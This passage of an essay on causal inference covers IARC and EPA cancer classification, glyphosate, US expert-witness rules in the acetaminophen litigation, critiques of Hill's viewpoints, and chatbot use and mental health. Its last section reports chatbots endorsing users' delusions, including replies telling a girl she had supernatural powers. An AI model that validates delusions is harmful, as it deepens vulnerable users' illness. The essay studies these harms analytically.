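| 3 | Not classifiable | Anything else, including animal tumours that arise in a way that does not occur in people |

A panel using these rules in 1964 could have put cigarettes in Group 1 even though smoke had rarely given animals lung cancer, because sufficient human evidence is enough by itself.

IARC's groups rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1, although smoking kills far more people. IARC identifies hazards, meaning substances capable of causing cancer, but does not estimate the risk at a given exposure.

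The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once used similar lettered groups, but its 2005 guidelines replaced them with five descriptions, from "carcinogenic to humans" to "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". EPA staff weigh all the evidence together, using a list adapted from Hill, rather than combining separate grades by rule. They write a narrative explaining their choice. They can limit a description to certain doses or routes of exposure, such as inhalation, and they then estimate the risk. A narrative can cover details that IARC's table misses, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

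### Glyphosate

In March 2015 IARC put the weedkiller glyphosate in Group 2A. Its panel found limited evidence that glyphosate causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma in people, sufficient evidence of cancer in animals, and strong evidence that it damages DNA. That November the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to be a cancer hazard. In 2016 a joint panel of the World Health Organization and the Food and Agriculture Organization judged it unlikely to pose a cancer risk through food, and in 2017 EPA called it "not likely" to cause cancer in people.

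The distinction between hazard and risk explains only part of this disagreement. The joint panel was asking about small residues in food, while IARC was asking whether glyphosate could cause cancer at all, so both could be right. But the European authority and the European Chemicals Agency also assessed hazard, and both reached a different conclusion from IARC. The Chemicals Agency decided in 2017 that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen.

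One reason is that IARC and the regulators looked at different evidence. IARC uses only publicly available studies, whereas the regulators also had unpublished ones from manufacturers. They also interpreted some of the same mouse experiments differently. IARC's panel treated rising trends in a few tumours as signs of cancer, while the regulators mostly attributed them to chance.

The human evidence on glyphosate was weak. IARC's pooled relative risk for lymphoma was 1.3 (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.65). The E-value is 1.9, so a modest confounder, perhaps another pesticide, could explain the association. In 2018, a large cohort study of American pesticide users found no overall association between glyphosate and lymphoma. IARC's grade of "limited" for the human evidence was therefore fair, and without the animal and mechanistic evidence IARC would have put glyphosate in Group 2B.

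In 2022 a federal appeals court set aside EPA's assessment of the danger to human health, partly because the agency had not followed its own cancer guidelines.

### How American judges screen experts

Someone who sues over a disease usually has to prove both *general causation*, that the product can cause the disease, and *specific causation*, that it caused their disease. Each must be more likely than not. On the simplest assumptions, a product with a relative risk of RR caused (RR − 1)/RR of the cases among exposed people. This is half the cases at a relative risk of 2, and one in six at 1.2. Some courts have therefore wanted a relative risk above 2 as proof of specific causation, although a smaller one can establish general causation.

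Federal judges also have to screen experts before a jury hears them. The Supreme Court imposed this duty in 1993 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin caused birth defects. Judges may consider whether scientists have tested an expert's method and published it after peer review, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether the field accepts it. In 1997 the Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion.

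Since a 2023 amendment, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has stated explicitly that the side calling an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Excluding an expert can end a case, because a plaintiff without an admissible expert on general causation cannot get to a jury.

Appeals courts have differed over how closely judges should examine an expert who uses Hill's viewpoints. Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician who had worked with benzene, developed a form of leukaemia too rare for researchers to study alone with any confidence. His expert, the toxicologist Martyn Smith, used Hill's viewpoints to combine several kinds of evidence. The trial judge found each piece of evidence inadequate and excluded his testimony. The First Circuit reversed the ruling in 2011 because Smith had based his argument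 on the evidence as a whole. It observed that "no algorithm exists" for applying Hill's guidelines. Milward eventually lost because the courts rejected his expert on specific causation, the question of whether benzene had caused his own leukaemia.

In 2017 the Third Circuit was stricter in a case about the antidepressant Zoloft and heart defects in babies. It upheld the exclusion of the families' statistician, who had treated parts of the evidence differently without adequate explanation. The court accepted Hill's method as generally reliable but required experts to explain how they reached a conclusion on each viewpoint and how they weighed the viewpoints.

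### The acetaminophen experts

Acetaminophen, or paracetamol, is the active ingredient of Tylenol and the painkiller doctors generally prefer for pregnant women. About 60 per cent of pregnant women in the United States take it. In 2021 a group of scientists and doctors published a statement urging pregnant women to use it cautiously because it might affect the child's brain, but they did not conclude that it caused harm. Families soon began suing the manufacturer and retailers, saying the drug had caused autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in their children.

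The federal cases went to Judge Denise Cote in Manhattan. The two sides agreed to deal with general causation first (Washington Legal Foundation, 2024). Cote called the families' five experts "eminently qualified" but excluded all of them (*In re Acetaminophen*, Southern District of New York, 2023). She objected that their "unstructured approach" allowed cherry-picking (*Lawsuits Claiming Tylenol Causes Autism Lack Scientific Support, Judge Finds*, Insurance Journal, 2023). She later dismissed about 550 cases. Other families called a new expert, the epidemiologist Roberta Ness, on ADHD alone, but Cote excluded her too (Cote, 2024).

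On 13 July 2026, in the Second Circuit's *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (2026), three appeals judges reversed much of this. They concentrated on the families' main expert, the epidemiologist Andrea Baccarelli, who had found all of Hill's viewpoints satisfied except specificity:

| Viewpoint | Baccarelli's opinion | Judge Cote's objection | The appeals court's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Moderate, with most relative risks between 1 and 2 | The ratios were small and many were not statistically significant | Scientists accept similar ratios for secondhand smoke and lung cancer |
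| Consistency | At least ten studies agreed on ADHD and three on autism | The autism studies conflicted | He had discussed their limitations and given reasons for using them |
| Specificity | Absent, but nearly irrelevant | Its absence called for more care about confounders | Many epidemiologists give it less weight than she did |
| Dose-response | Risk rose with days of use | No study had recorded the actual doses | Days of use were the best available measure |
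| Plausibility | Several possible mechanisms | These were only hypotheses | The mechanism has to be plausible, not proven |

The appeals court was closer to Hill's view on strength and plausibility, neither of which he had required. On strength, the judges also cited *Hardeman v. Monsanto*, a 2021 glyphosate case in which another appeals court had refused to require a ratio above 2. The Supreme Court overturned *Hardeman* in June 2026 on other grounds.

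Cote had also objected that Baccarelli analysed autism, ADHD and related symptoms together, which could hide weak evidence about autism. The Second Circuit replied that scientists often group related outcomes, and that the manufacturer's own researchers had done so with this drug. The approach was therefore respectable, but Cote's worry was reasonable, because one study had found an association with autism only in children who also had a severe form of ADHD, and another only in autistic children without ADHD. Cote criticised Baccarelli for not addressing this conflict, and the appeals judges did not resolve it.

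### Fisher's objection returns

Cote thought Baccarelli's failure to deal properly with genetic confounding was enough by itself to exclude his opinion. Genes account for about 80 per cent of the variation in autism and 74 per cent in ADHD, and mothers with a genetic tendency to ADHD may take more acetaminophen. Fisher proposed this kind of hidden cause for smoking, but it is much more plausible here. An analysis of six European cohorts found ratios of 1.19 for autism symptoms and 1.21 for ADHD symptoms. These ratios have E-values of about 1.7, compared with 21 for smoking and lung cancer in Hammond and Horn's study.

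Norwegian researchers tested this explanation in two ways. In a 2021 study, children whose mothers had used acetaminophen for at least 29 days had 2.02 times the usual risk of ADHD. When the researchers compared siblings, the ratio fell to 1.06, though the confidence interval, from 0.51 to 2.05, still included a doubling. An earlier study used fathers as a negative control, because a father's use should matter much less than a mother's if the drug harms the fetus directly. Children whose fathers took acetaminophen for at least 29 days before conception had 2.06 times the usual risk of ADHD, almost the same as the ratio of 2.20 for children whose mothers took it in pregnancy.

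Baccarelli answered that comparing siblings tends to understate a real effect. He also suggested that fathers' use might partly reflect mothers' use, because couples share medicine cabinets, or that the drug might act through sperm. The appeals court accepted these as ordinary scientific arguments for a jury to assess.

Cote had a better point about how Baccarelli graded the sibling studies. He downgraded the 2021 study partly because it was small, but he rated an earlier one that supported him as strong evidence. The earlier study had 134 pairs of siblings who differed in long exposure to the drug, and the 2021 study had 380 such families. If sibling comparisons understate real effects, a positive result deserves more weight than a negative one, but that cannot justify calling the larger study too small. Cote found this inconsistency in Baccarelli's use of a second method, the Navigation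 Guide, which the appeals judges did not review.

### The exclusions that survived

The Second Circuit also restored the psychiatrist Eric Hollander's testimony on the overlap between the two disorders and the toxicologist Brandon Pearson's testimony on animal studies. It did not resolve Ness's position, and it upheld the other two exclusions.

Robert Cabrera, an expert on birth defects, had also found every viewpoint except specificity satisfied, but he did not explain how much weight he gave each one or how they fitted together. The appeals judges wrote that the factors "do not function as independent check-boxes". A juror who rejected Cabrera's view on dose-response, for example, could not tell whether his conclusion would still hold. Baccarelli had at least said he relied most on consistency, strength and dose-response.

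Neither Hill nor the Surgeon General's committee had assigned weights, and the Second Circuit acknowledged some evidence that scientists do not always consider this necessary. But it upheld the exclusion because earlier decisions required an explanation. An American court might therefore exclude the testimony of an expert who followed the 1964 committee's method too closely, even though the committee was right about lung cancer.

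The pharmacologist Stan Louie made a plainer mistake. He testified that taking the drug for at least 28 days doubled the risk of autism and ADHD. The studies he cited had found roughly doubled risks on average among women who took it for between about 28 days and a whole pregnancy. The risk after exactly 28 days could have been much lower, because women who took it for months could have raised the average. None of those studies had looked at autism diagnoses.

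The law professor David Bernstein, in Reason's *The Second Circuit's Problematic Rule 702 Analysis in its Recent Tylenol Decision* (2026), objects that the court reduced the judge's job to keeping out "junk science", when Rule 702 also excludes unreliable opinions that are much better than junk. His reading of the rule is fair, but the court also said that trial judges must take a "hard look" at how experts apply their methods. Law360's *Tylenol Maker Seeks 2nd Circ. Relook In Autism, ADHD Suits* reports that Tylenol's manufacturer Kenvue and several retailers asked the court to reconsider, saying it had wrongly restricted trial judges. The court refused, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits*.

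The cases have therefore gone back to Cote, who may ask both sides to address newer studies. The appeals court did not decide whether acetaminophen causes autism. The Straits Times' *US appeals court revives hundreds of private lawsuits linking Tylenol to autism* (2026) notes that the court also distanced itself from the political debate, which had become heated after the Trump administration urged pregnant women to avoid Tylenol in 2025.

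### Social media in Los Angeles

Young people and their parents have also sued social media companies in California, blaming the design of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube for harm to minors. The companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court to exclude all eleven of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. In *Social Media Cases* (2025), decided on 22 September, she let most of them testify.

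Under California's own test, judges must exclude opinions based on speculation or faulty logic but should not settle scientific disputes. Kuhl relied on a 2024 appeal about a railway worker who had breathed diesel exhaust and died of lymphoma. His son's expert could not cite a study concluding that diesel exhaust causes lymphoma, and IARC had not reached that conclusion either. The appeals court let the expert testify, partly because the first victims of a new hazard would otherwise have to wait for the research.

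The companies preferred a 2023 case about a diabetes drug and heart failure. The expert in that case had relied on a single trial while admitting that its result might be due to chance. The court also found faults in how he had applied six of Hill's nine viewpoints. The companies further argued that no expert could separate the effects of a platform's design from those of its users' posts, for which federal law generally protects the companies from liability. Kuhl found this argument too general to justify excluding every expert, but separating the two effects is difficult for researchers.

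In March 2026, the jury in the first of these cases to reach a verdict found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. The jurors had to decide whether the platforms had been a substantial factor in her own injuries, so their verdict concerned specific as well as general causation. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law, but that case was mainly about whether the company had misled the public. Neither verdict binds the juries in the many similar cases. People suing over AI chatbots also have to prove that the product caused the harm.

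### Does the method restrain experts?

The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for federal judges, reached its fourth edition in 2025. It calls specificity "highly debatable" as a test and explains that epidemiology cannot strictly prove causation but can sometimes justify a very strong inference. The appeals court took its list of Hill's viewpoints from the fourth edition, while Cote had used the 2011 edition. The manual gives judges common definitions, but it cannot settle how fully the evidence must satisfy each viewpoint.

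People who think the method restrains experts can point out that it gave Cote more to check than a bare professional opinion would have. Because Baccarelli had to defend his view on consistency, she could ask why he had left out a 2023 review that described the autism studies as too few or too varied to combine. The requirement that experts explain how they weighted each viewpoint also removed Cabrera's list of satisfied viewpoints from the case.

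However, the method did not stop qualified people from reaching opposite conclusions. Baccarelli, Cabrera and Hollander all used it to conclude that acetaminophen causes both disorders, while the US Food and Drug Administration had repeatedly found that similar evidence could not settle the question. Baccarelli counted Hill's experiment viewpoint as satisfied because of animal studies, although nobody had done the experiment on people. In 2022 he and his co-authors had written that more work was needed before anyone recommended changing medical practice. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but calling his opinion a Bradford Hill analysis makes it sound more settled than it was. Explaining the weight given to each viewpoint does not solve this problem, because an expert can choose the weights after deciding on the answer.

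The problem is worse in court because each side chooses and pays experts who will support it, whereas IARC chooses its own panels and looks for scientists without a stake in the result. A study that could have contradicted the expert is a better check than finding that another of Hill's viewpoints is satisfied. The sibling comparison and the analysis of fathers' use of the drug were both tests of this kind, though Baccarelli found reasons to discount them too.

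## Criticism from modern causal inference, 1976 to 2026

Expert witnesses can use Hill's viewpoints to reach opposite conclusions partly because he never defined a causal effect or explained how to measure one. From the 1970s, epidemiologists and statisticians developed their own definitions and methods, and some concluded that much of his list was unreliable.

### Comparing people with themselves

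Smoking caused a man's lung cancer if he smoked, got the disease, and would not have got it had he never smoked. Let Y₁ be his outcome if he smokes and Y₀ his outcome if he does not, where 1 means lung cancer and 0 means none. The causal effect of smoking on him is Y₁ − Y₀. Only one of the two outcomes happens, so nobody can observe this difference. Researchers instead estimate an average effect by comparing the risk if everyone in a group smoked with the risk if nobody in that group did.

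Comparing smokers with non-smokers can misstate how much smoking changed the smokers' risk. Suzuki (2025), in *Unraveling Causality*, invents a study in which 390 of every 1,000 exposed people fall ill, compared with 300 of every 1,000 unexposed people, a relative risk of 1.3. A researcher with real data would see only that figure, but Suzuki's invented data also include what would have happened if each group's exposure had been reversed. Without the exposure, 340 of every 1,000 exposed people would still have fallen ill, so it multiplied their risk by only about 1.15. It would have multiplied the unexposed people's risk by 1.5.

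To estimate an average effect from observation, researchers have to make assumptions. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, name three common ones:

- *Exchangeability* means that smokers, had they not smoked, would have fallen ill at the same rate as non-smokers who resemble them in everything the researchers adjusted for. Fisher's gene hypothesis denies this.
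- *Positivity* means that people of every such kind have some chance of smoking and some chance of not smoking. Otherwise there is nobody to compare.
- *Consistency*, which has nothing to do with Hill's viewpoint of the same name, means that people who happen to have an exposure fare as they would if someone had assigned it to them.

Data can reveal a failure of positivity, but they cannot establish exchangeability, because that depends on outcomes that never happened.

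### A small causal diagram

A *causal diagram* has an arrow from each cause to its effects, so readers can see what a study assumes. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, use a simplified example about alcohol and active tuberculosis:

- overcrowding → drinking
- overcrowding → tuberculosis
- drinking → tuberculosis
- overcrowding → head lice

The researchers want to know whether drinking causes tuberculosis. Overcrowding is a confounder, so they compare drinkers with non-drinkers in equally crowded homes. They use head lice as a negative control. Drinking does not cause lice, so if drinkers still have more lice than non-drinkers in equally crowded homes, the researchers have probably measured overcrowding badly, and their tuberculosis result is suspect.

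Causal diagrams also show when adjusting for a variable introduces bias. Smoking in pregnancy makes babies small, and so do some far more dangerous birth defects. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 babies have a defect that makes them small, and 10 of those 20 die from it. Among smokers' babies, smoking makes another 100 in every 1,000 small, and 2 of those die from it. Smokers then lose 12 babies in every 1,000 and non-smokers lose 10. But among small babies alone, 10 per cent of the smokers' babies die, compared with 50 per cent of the non-smokers'. Smoking looks protective in this comparison because a non-smoker's baby is small only if it has a defect.

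Daniel and colleagues defend this explanation of a real paradox in birthweight studies. Berkson's hospital bias works similarly, and Pearce and Lawlor (2017), in *Causal inference*, write that diagrams have made it much easier to understand.

### Rothman's component causes

In 1976 Kenneth Rothman proposed a model that bears on Hill's first viewpoint, strength. He treated each way of getting a disease as a set of *component causes* that together make it inevitable. If any component is missing, that mechanism does not produce the disease. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains that drinking contaminated water does not give someone cholera unless other factors are also present.

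Suppose that an exposure causes a disease in everyone who also has a particular partner cause, such as an inherited weakness, and that other mechanisms produce the disease independently:

| People with the partner cause | Risk from other mechanisms | Risk if exposed | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1% | 10.9% | 10.9 |
| 10% | 5% | 14.5% | 2.9 |

The exposure acts the same way in all three populations, but the relative risk rises from about 2 to about 11 when the partner cause is more common, and drops to about 3 when other mechanisms cause more disease. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) use the model to show that the strength of a cause depends on how common its partner causes are, so it is not a property of the cause alone.

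A weak association can thus come from a cause that severely harms a few people. But this argument does less to weaken Hill's reason for putting strength first. He wanted to know whether a confounder could have produced the association. By Cornfield's inequality, the answer depends on the relative risk in the people studied, regardless of why it is large or small. According to *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, Rothman and Greenland accepted that small biases alone cannot produce a strong association.

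The model also allows genes and tobacco to cause the same cancer, so Fisher's opponents did not have to choose between them. If a lung cancer needed both smoking and an inherited susceptibility, removing either would have prevented it, so both caused it. Smoking could therefore account for 90 per cent of lung cancers, and genes could account for most of those same cancers.

### Exceptions to the other viewpoints

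Rothman and Greenland found exceptions to most of Hill's other viewpoints. A blood transfusion can infect someone with HIV, but only if the blood contains the virus, so studies in places without HIV would find no effect. Inconsistent results therefore do not show that an exposure is harmless everywhere. Smoking itself is an exception to specificity. They dismissed analogy because scientists "can find analogies everywhere".

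The dose-response criterion can mislead in both directions. Crowding spreads tuberculosis, so if people in more crowded homes drink more, tuberculosis will rise with drinking even if alcohol has no effect on it. A cause may also show no gradient. Shimonovich and colleagues mention allergens, which may act only above a threshold, and studies of asthma patients have found no dose-response relationship between inhaled corticosteroids and lung function.

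Hill had said that none of his viewpoints was indispensable, so most of these exceptions count against people who treat the viewpoints as criteria more than against him. He was less careful about dose-response. He thought it added "a very great deal" to the evidence on smoking, and he mentioned the difficulty of measuring exposure but not the possibility that a confounder might rise with the dose.

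Rothman and Greenland concluded that epidemiologists should stop using criteria to decide whether an effect exists and should instead treat causal inference as "an exercise in measurement of an effect". A researcher would then report how large the effect probably is and how much bias might have changed the estimate.

### What is left of the nine

In 2005, Michael Höfler examined what researchers need to know before they can rely on each of Hill's nine viewpoints. He found that seven depend on a theory of the whole causal system, not just of the exposure and the disease. For example, cycle helmets should prevent head injuries but not broken legs, so if people who wear helmets also break fewer legs, they are probably more careful riders. This test works because everyone knows what a helmet does, but in 1950 nobody knew which diseases smoking would not affect.

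Höfler thought that in very complex systems, deciding whether to apply one of Hill's viewpoints is little better than tossing a coin. He preferred *multiple bias modelling*, in which researchers assign probabilities to the possible sizes of each bias and use them to recalculate the effect.

Phillips and Goodman replied that counterfactuals only supply a definition of cause that Hill and most other people already shared. *Educational note* provides good evidence for this by quoting Lilienfeld, who wrote in 1957 that a factor is a cause of a disease if reducing exposure to it reduces the disease. Höfler (2006), in *Getting causal considerations back on the right track*, answered that Hill's viewpoints are too controversial to count as common sense and are likely to fail in complex systems. He was right that the viewpoints need support from a theory, but bias modelling needs one too, and researchers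 must still guess how large the biases are.

Shimonovich and colleagues compared Hill's viewpoints with causal diagrams, component causes and GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence. Their conclusions were more favourable:

| Viewpoint | What they would keep |
|---|---|
| Strength | Yes, judged against the confounding that might remain |
| Consistency | Unexplained disagreement between studies counts against a cause, but an effect may differ between populations for good reasons |
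| Specificity | Rarely useful itself, but negative controls such as head lice can expose confounding |
| Temporality | Unchanged |
| Dose-response | Weaker evidence than people commonly assume |
| Plausibility | Yes, with the supposed mechanism drawn in a diagram so that others can challenge it |
| Coherence | No clear use |
| Experiment | Yes, including natural experiments |
| Analogy | No clear use |

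Coherence was probably dismissed too quickly. The three methods make little use of it, but that may be a gap in the methods. The 1964 committee used coherence as a real test of the theory when it checked whether smoking could explain the difference between men's and women's death rates.

### Specificity as a formal test

Hill looked at how many diseases an exposure was associated with. Miao (2025), in *Leveraging specificity for causal inference in observational studies*, instead makes an assumption about how many it actually causes, and uses this to detect hidden confounding. In the simplest version, the observed association between an exposure and a disease is

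causal effect + (δ × α)

where δ measures how closely a hidden factor goes with the exposure and α measures how much it raises the disease. Suppose the hidden factor is bad temper, and researchers find these numbers of extra cases per 10,000 people with each habit, after allowing for the other two habits:

| Habit | Accidents | Ulcers | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Smoking | 2 | 4 | 26 |
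| Gambling | 3 | 6 | 9 |

If bad temper produced all these associations, every figure for smoking would be twice the figure for coffee. The figure for smoking and lung cancer would then be 6, but it is 26, so smoking itself accounts for the other 20. Miao's specificity score measures departures from such a pattern, and a score above a certain limit is evidence of a causal effect.

The calculation works only if enough of the possible effects are zero. If most of these habits caused most of these diseases, researchers could not find the pattern that bad temper produces in the table. But the assumption can be loose. If three of the ten exposures in a study affect the disease, researchers need only assume that no more than eight do. They must also assume a limit on how many diseases each exposure affects.

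Smoking is poorly suited to this test because it causes so many diseases. Miao suggests measuring the constituents of smoke separately, since tobacco-specific nitrosamines are linked to lung cancer and 4-aminobiphenyl to bladder cancer. But smokers inhale these constituents together, so it would be hard to separate their effects in people.

### Why judgment remains

The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke and two colleagues argued in 2016 that some advocates of the new methods had become too restrictive in wanting every causal question to specify an intervention. These advocates thought it too vague to say that obesity kills, for example, because losing weight through exercise might affect health differently from losing it through liposuction. Their paper, *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, points out that exercise is vague too, since running and boxing may have different effects,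 and that nobody can specify an intervention completely.

Vandenbroucke and his colleagues mainly objected that a method for analysing one study does not show how to combine evidence from many. They recommended *triangulation*, or checking a conclusion with methods that have different weaknesses. For example, if mothers who smoked had worse pregnancy outcomes only because smokers live differently, fathers' smoking should show a similar association with those outcomes. It showed very little association, which suggests that the mothers' smoking did the harm.

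Even weak evidence can be useful if it contradicts a rival explanation. Vandenbroucke and his colleagues cite the national rise in lung cancer, which was too fast for genes to explain, and say it defeated Fisher's genetic hypothesis. They overstate the point, because Fisher had already conceded that genes could not explain the rise. Triangulation fails if every method has the same weakness, and in every study of smoking in the 1950s, people had chosen for themselves whether to smoke.

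Daniel and colleagues replied that most users of formal methods do not require interventions to be feasible and do not think trials are always best. They also objected to citing "cherry-picked" successes such as smoking while ignoring the many times informal reasoning failed. They gave a good example of what formal methods can add. When a trial of hormone replacement therapy contradicted observational studies, many people blamed confounding. Hernán and colleagues then reanalysed observational data to imitate the trial, using similar rules about which women to include and how long to follow them, and the contradiction nearly disappeared. Differences in design and analysis therefore seem to explain much of the contradiction.

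Formal methods cannot replace judgment, because exchangeability remains an assumption and a causal diagram includes only the causes that someone thought to include. *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* argues that statistical models also depend on subjective choices. But formal methods make it easier for critics to see which assumption they dispute. European regulators now use both Hill's viewpoints and formal methods. EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* presents the viewpoints alongside component causes and counterfactuals.

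### Would newer standards have settled the smoking question sooner?

Modern methods might have saved a few years in judging the evidence on lung cancer. GRADE starts evidence from randomised trials at "high" and evidence from other studies at "low". Reviewers can then raise the rating by one step for a large effect, two for a very large one and one for a dose-response. By 1956 the cohort studies had found that heavy smokers died of lung cancer more than 20 times as often as non-smokers, and that the risk rose with the amount smoked. Even if reviewers had taken off a step because so many doctors had not replied to the questionnaire, the evidence would have reached "high". When Fisher proposed that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer, researchers could also have calculated immediately, instead of two years later, how common the gene had to be among smokers to explain the association.

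Causal diagrams would have helped Doll and Hill less, because in 1950 they did not know that smoking causes heart disease and so would not have drawn the arrow that revealed the problem with their controls.

Applying these standards strictly could have delayed the conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody could prove exchangeability, meaning that smokers and nonsmokers would have had the same cancer risk if their smoking had been the same. Fisher could have added a gene that influenced both smoking and lung cancer to any causal diagram. Comparisons of identical twins with different smoking habits would not have been available until 1996. Cigarette companies could also have disputed the evidence by citing GRADE, which initially rates all evidence from studies without random assignment as "low" certainty.

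Newer standards might have made more difference to the judgment on coronary disease, which the 1964 committee called "not proven" as an effect of smoking. In the studies it pooled, cigarette smokers had 4,746 more coronary deaths than expected at non-smokers' rates. The committee could have estimated the effect instead of giving a verdict. Even if confounding accounted for half of these extra deaths, the remaining 2,373 would outnumber the 1,663 extra deaths from lung cancer.

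## Reported harms to chatbot users as a test case, 2023 to 2026

Of the harms that people attribute to AI, mental illness in chatbot users most resembles lung cancer in smokers, because the exposure is common and doctors can count the cases. OpenAI said in February 2026 that 900 million people used ChatGPT every week. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that a third of the 2,028 British adults surveyed had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year.

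The main worry is psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions (fixed false beliefs). In 2023 the psychiatrist Østergaard suggested that realistic conversations with AI could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, as *The Parallel Consultation* recounts. Reports of such cases, and of suicides after long conversations with chatbots, multiplied in 2025.

### Case reports, press counts and a survey

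Some of the evidence comes from doctors' reports on single patients. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had delusions of grandeur and was hearing voices. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages from the previous three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and had not slept for a week, and either could have contributed to her symptoms. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors thought the chatbot was one of several factors and not the main cause.

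The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for *The Observer*, found 26 lawsuits and reported cases alleging wrongful death or serious psychiatric harm. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected another 376 reports from people who contacted it.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the same group, about half of them from relatives, partners or friends. Pairs of clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Four reports described a suicide. The clinicians had only short, unverified accounts to assess, and their first ratings for delusions agreed in 71 per cent of cases.

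All these reports belong in one cell of the two-by-two table for comparing smokers with non-smokers, the cell for people who were exposed and fell ill. They show that something may be wrong and what to look for. Morrin and his colleagues call their findings a preliminary signal and not evidence of cause.

### OpenAI's 560,000 users

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The two groups overlap. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, these shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

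The first figure has no comparison group, though people have often cited it as evidence that ChatGPT makes people psychotic. If 0.07 per cent of similar people who did not use chatbots showed the same signs in a week, the relative risk would be 1. If 0.035 per cent did, it would be 2, and if 0.14 per cent did, users would have half the risk of non-users. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, so 800 million people chosen at random would include about 2.7 million with the disorder. OpenAI could therefore have found 560,000 users with signs of psychosis whether ChatGPT had harmed many of them or none.

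The count is uncertain. OpenAI warned that a screening system for rare conditions can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 160,000 users really showed these signs and the system detected them all, wrongly flagging one in every 2,000 of the other users would add 400,000 false alarms and produce the same total of 560,000. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, even members of OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing do not know how the company calculated its figure.

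The estimate is still a good reason to make ChatGPT respond well to people in crisis, because a great many of them may be using it, whatever caused their illness.

### Did the illness come first?

People who are becoming ill may turn to chatbots, which would produce an association between chatbot use and illness even if chatbots were harmless. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Doctors had diagnosed psychosis and treated him for six weeks before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot.

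Smokers usually started decades before their first symptoms, but the gap is far shorter with chatbots. In the Human Line reports that gave dates, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months and the median length of symptoms was 4 months. Psychosis often develops over months, and a person who is withdrawing from friends and sleeping badly has more time to talk to a chatbot at night.

The content of a delusion also does not show whether it began before or after the chatbot use. Nearly half of the people with delusions in these reports believed that an AI was conscious, but *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have built new technologies into their delusions for over a century.

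Researchers have studied the order of events more closely for loneliness. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with one question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. With a broader measure, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

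Causation may run in both directions. A man might consult a chatbot because he is already suspicious of his neighbours, and its agreement might then turn his suspicion into a delusion. In Rothman's terms, his vulnerability and the chatbot would both be component causes.

### What the trials found

Researchers can assign people to different chatbots for a month, but they could never have made people smoke for thirty years. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such chatbot trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

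People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting scores. This result drew the most attention, but the trial did not randomize how long people talked. Average use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day, and people who were growing lonelier may have chosen to talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one at all does harm.

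Even the randomised comparison is hard to interpret. After adjusting for amount of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely than those with text. But the engaging voice led people to talk longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can create a bias, as in the studies of smoking and birthweight.

Kirk and colleagues, at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, randomised a suspected cause directly. They altered the internal workings of an open model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. The 2,028 adults talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones:

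| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found it (0–100) | +7.4 | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

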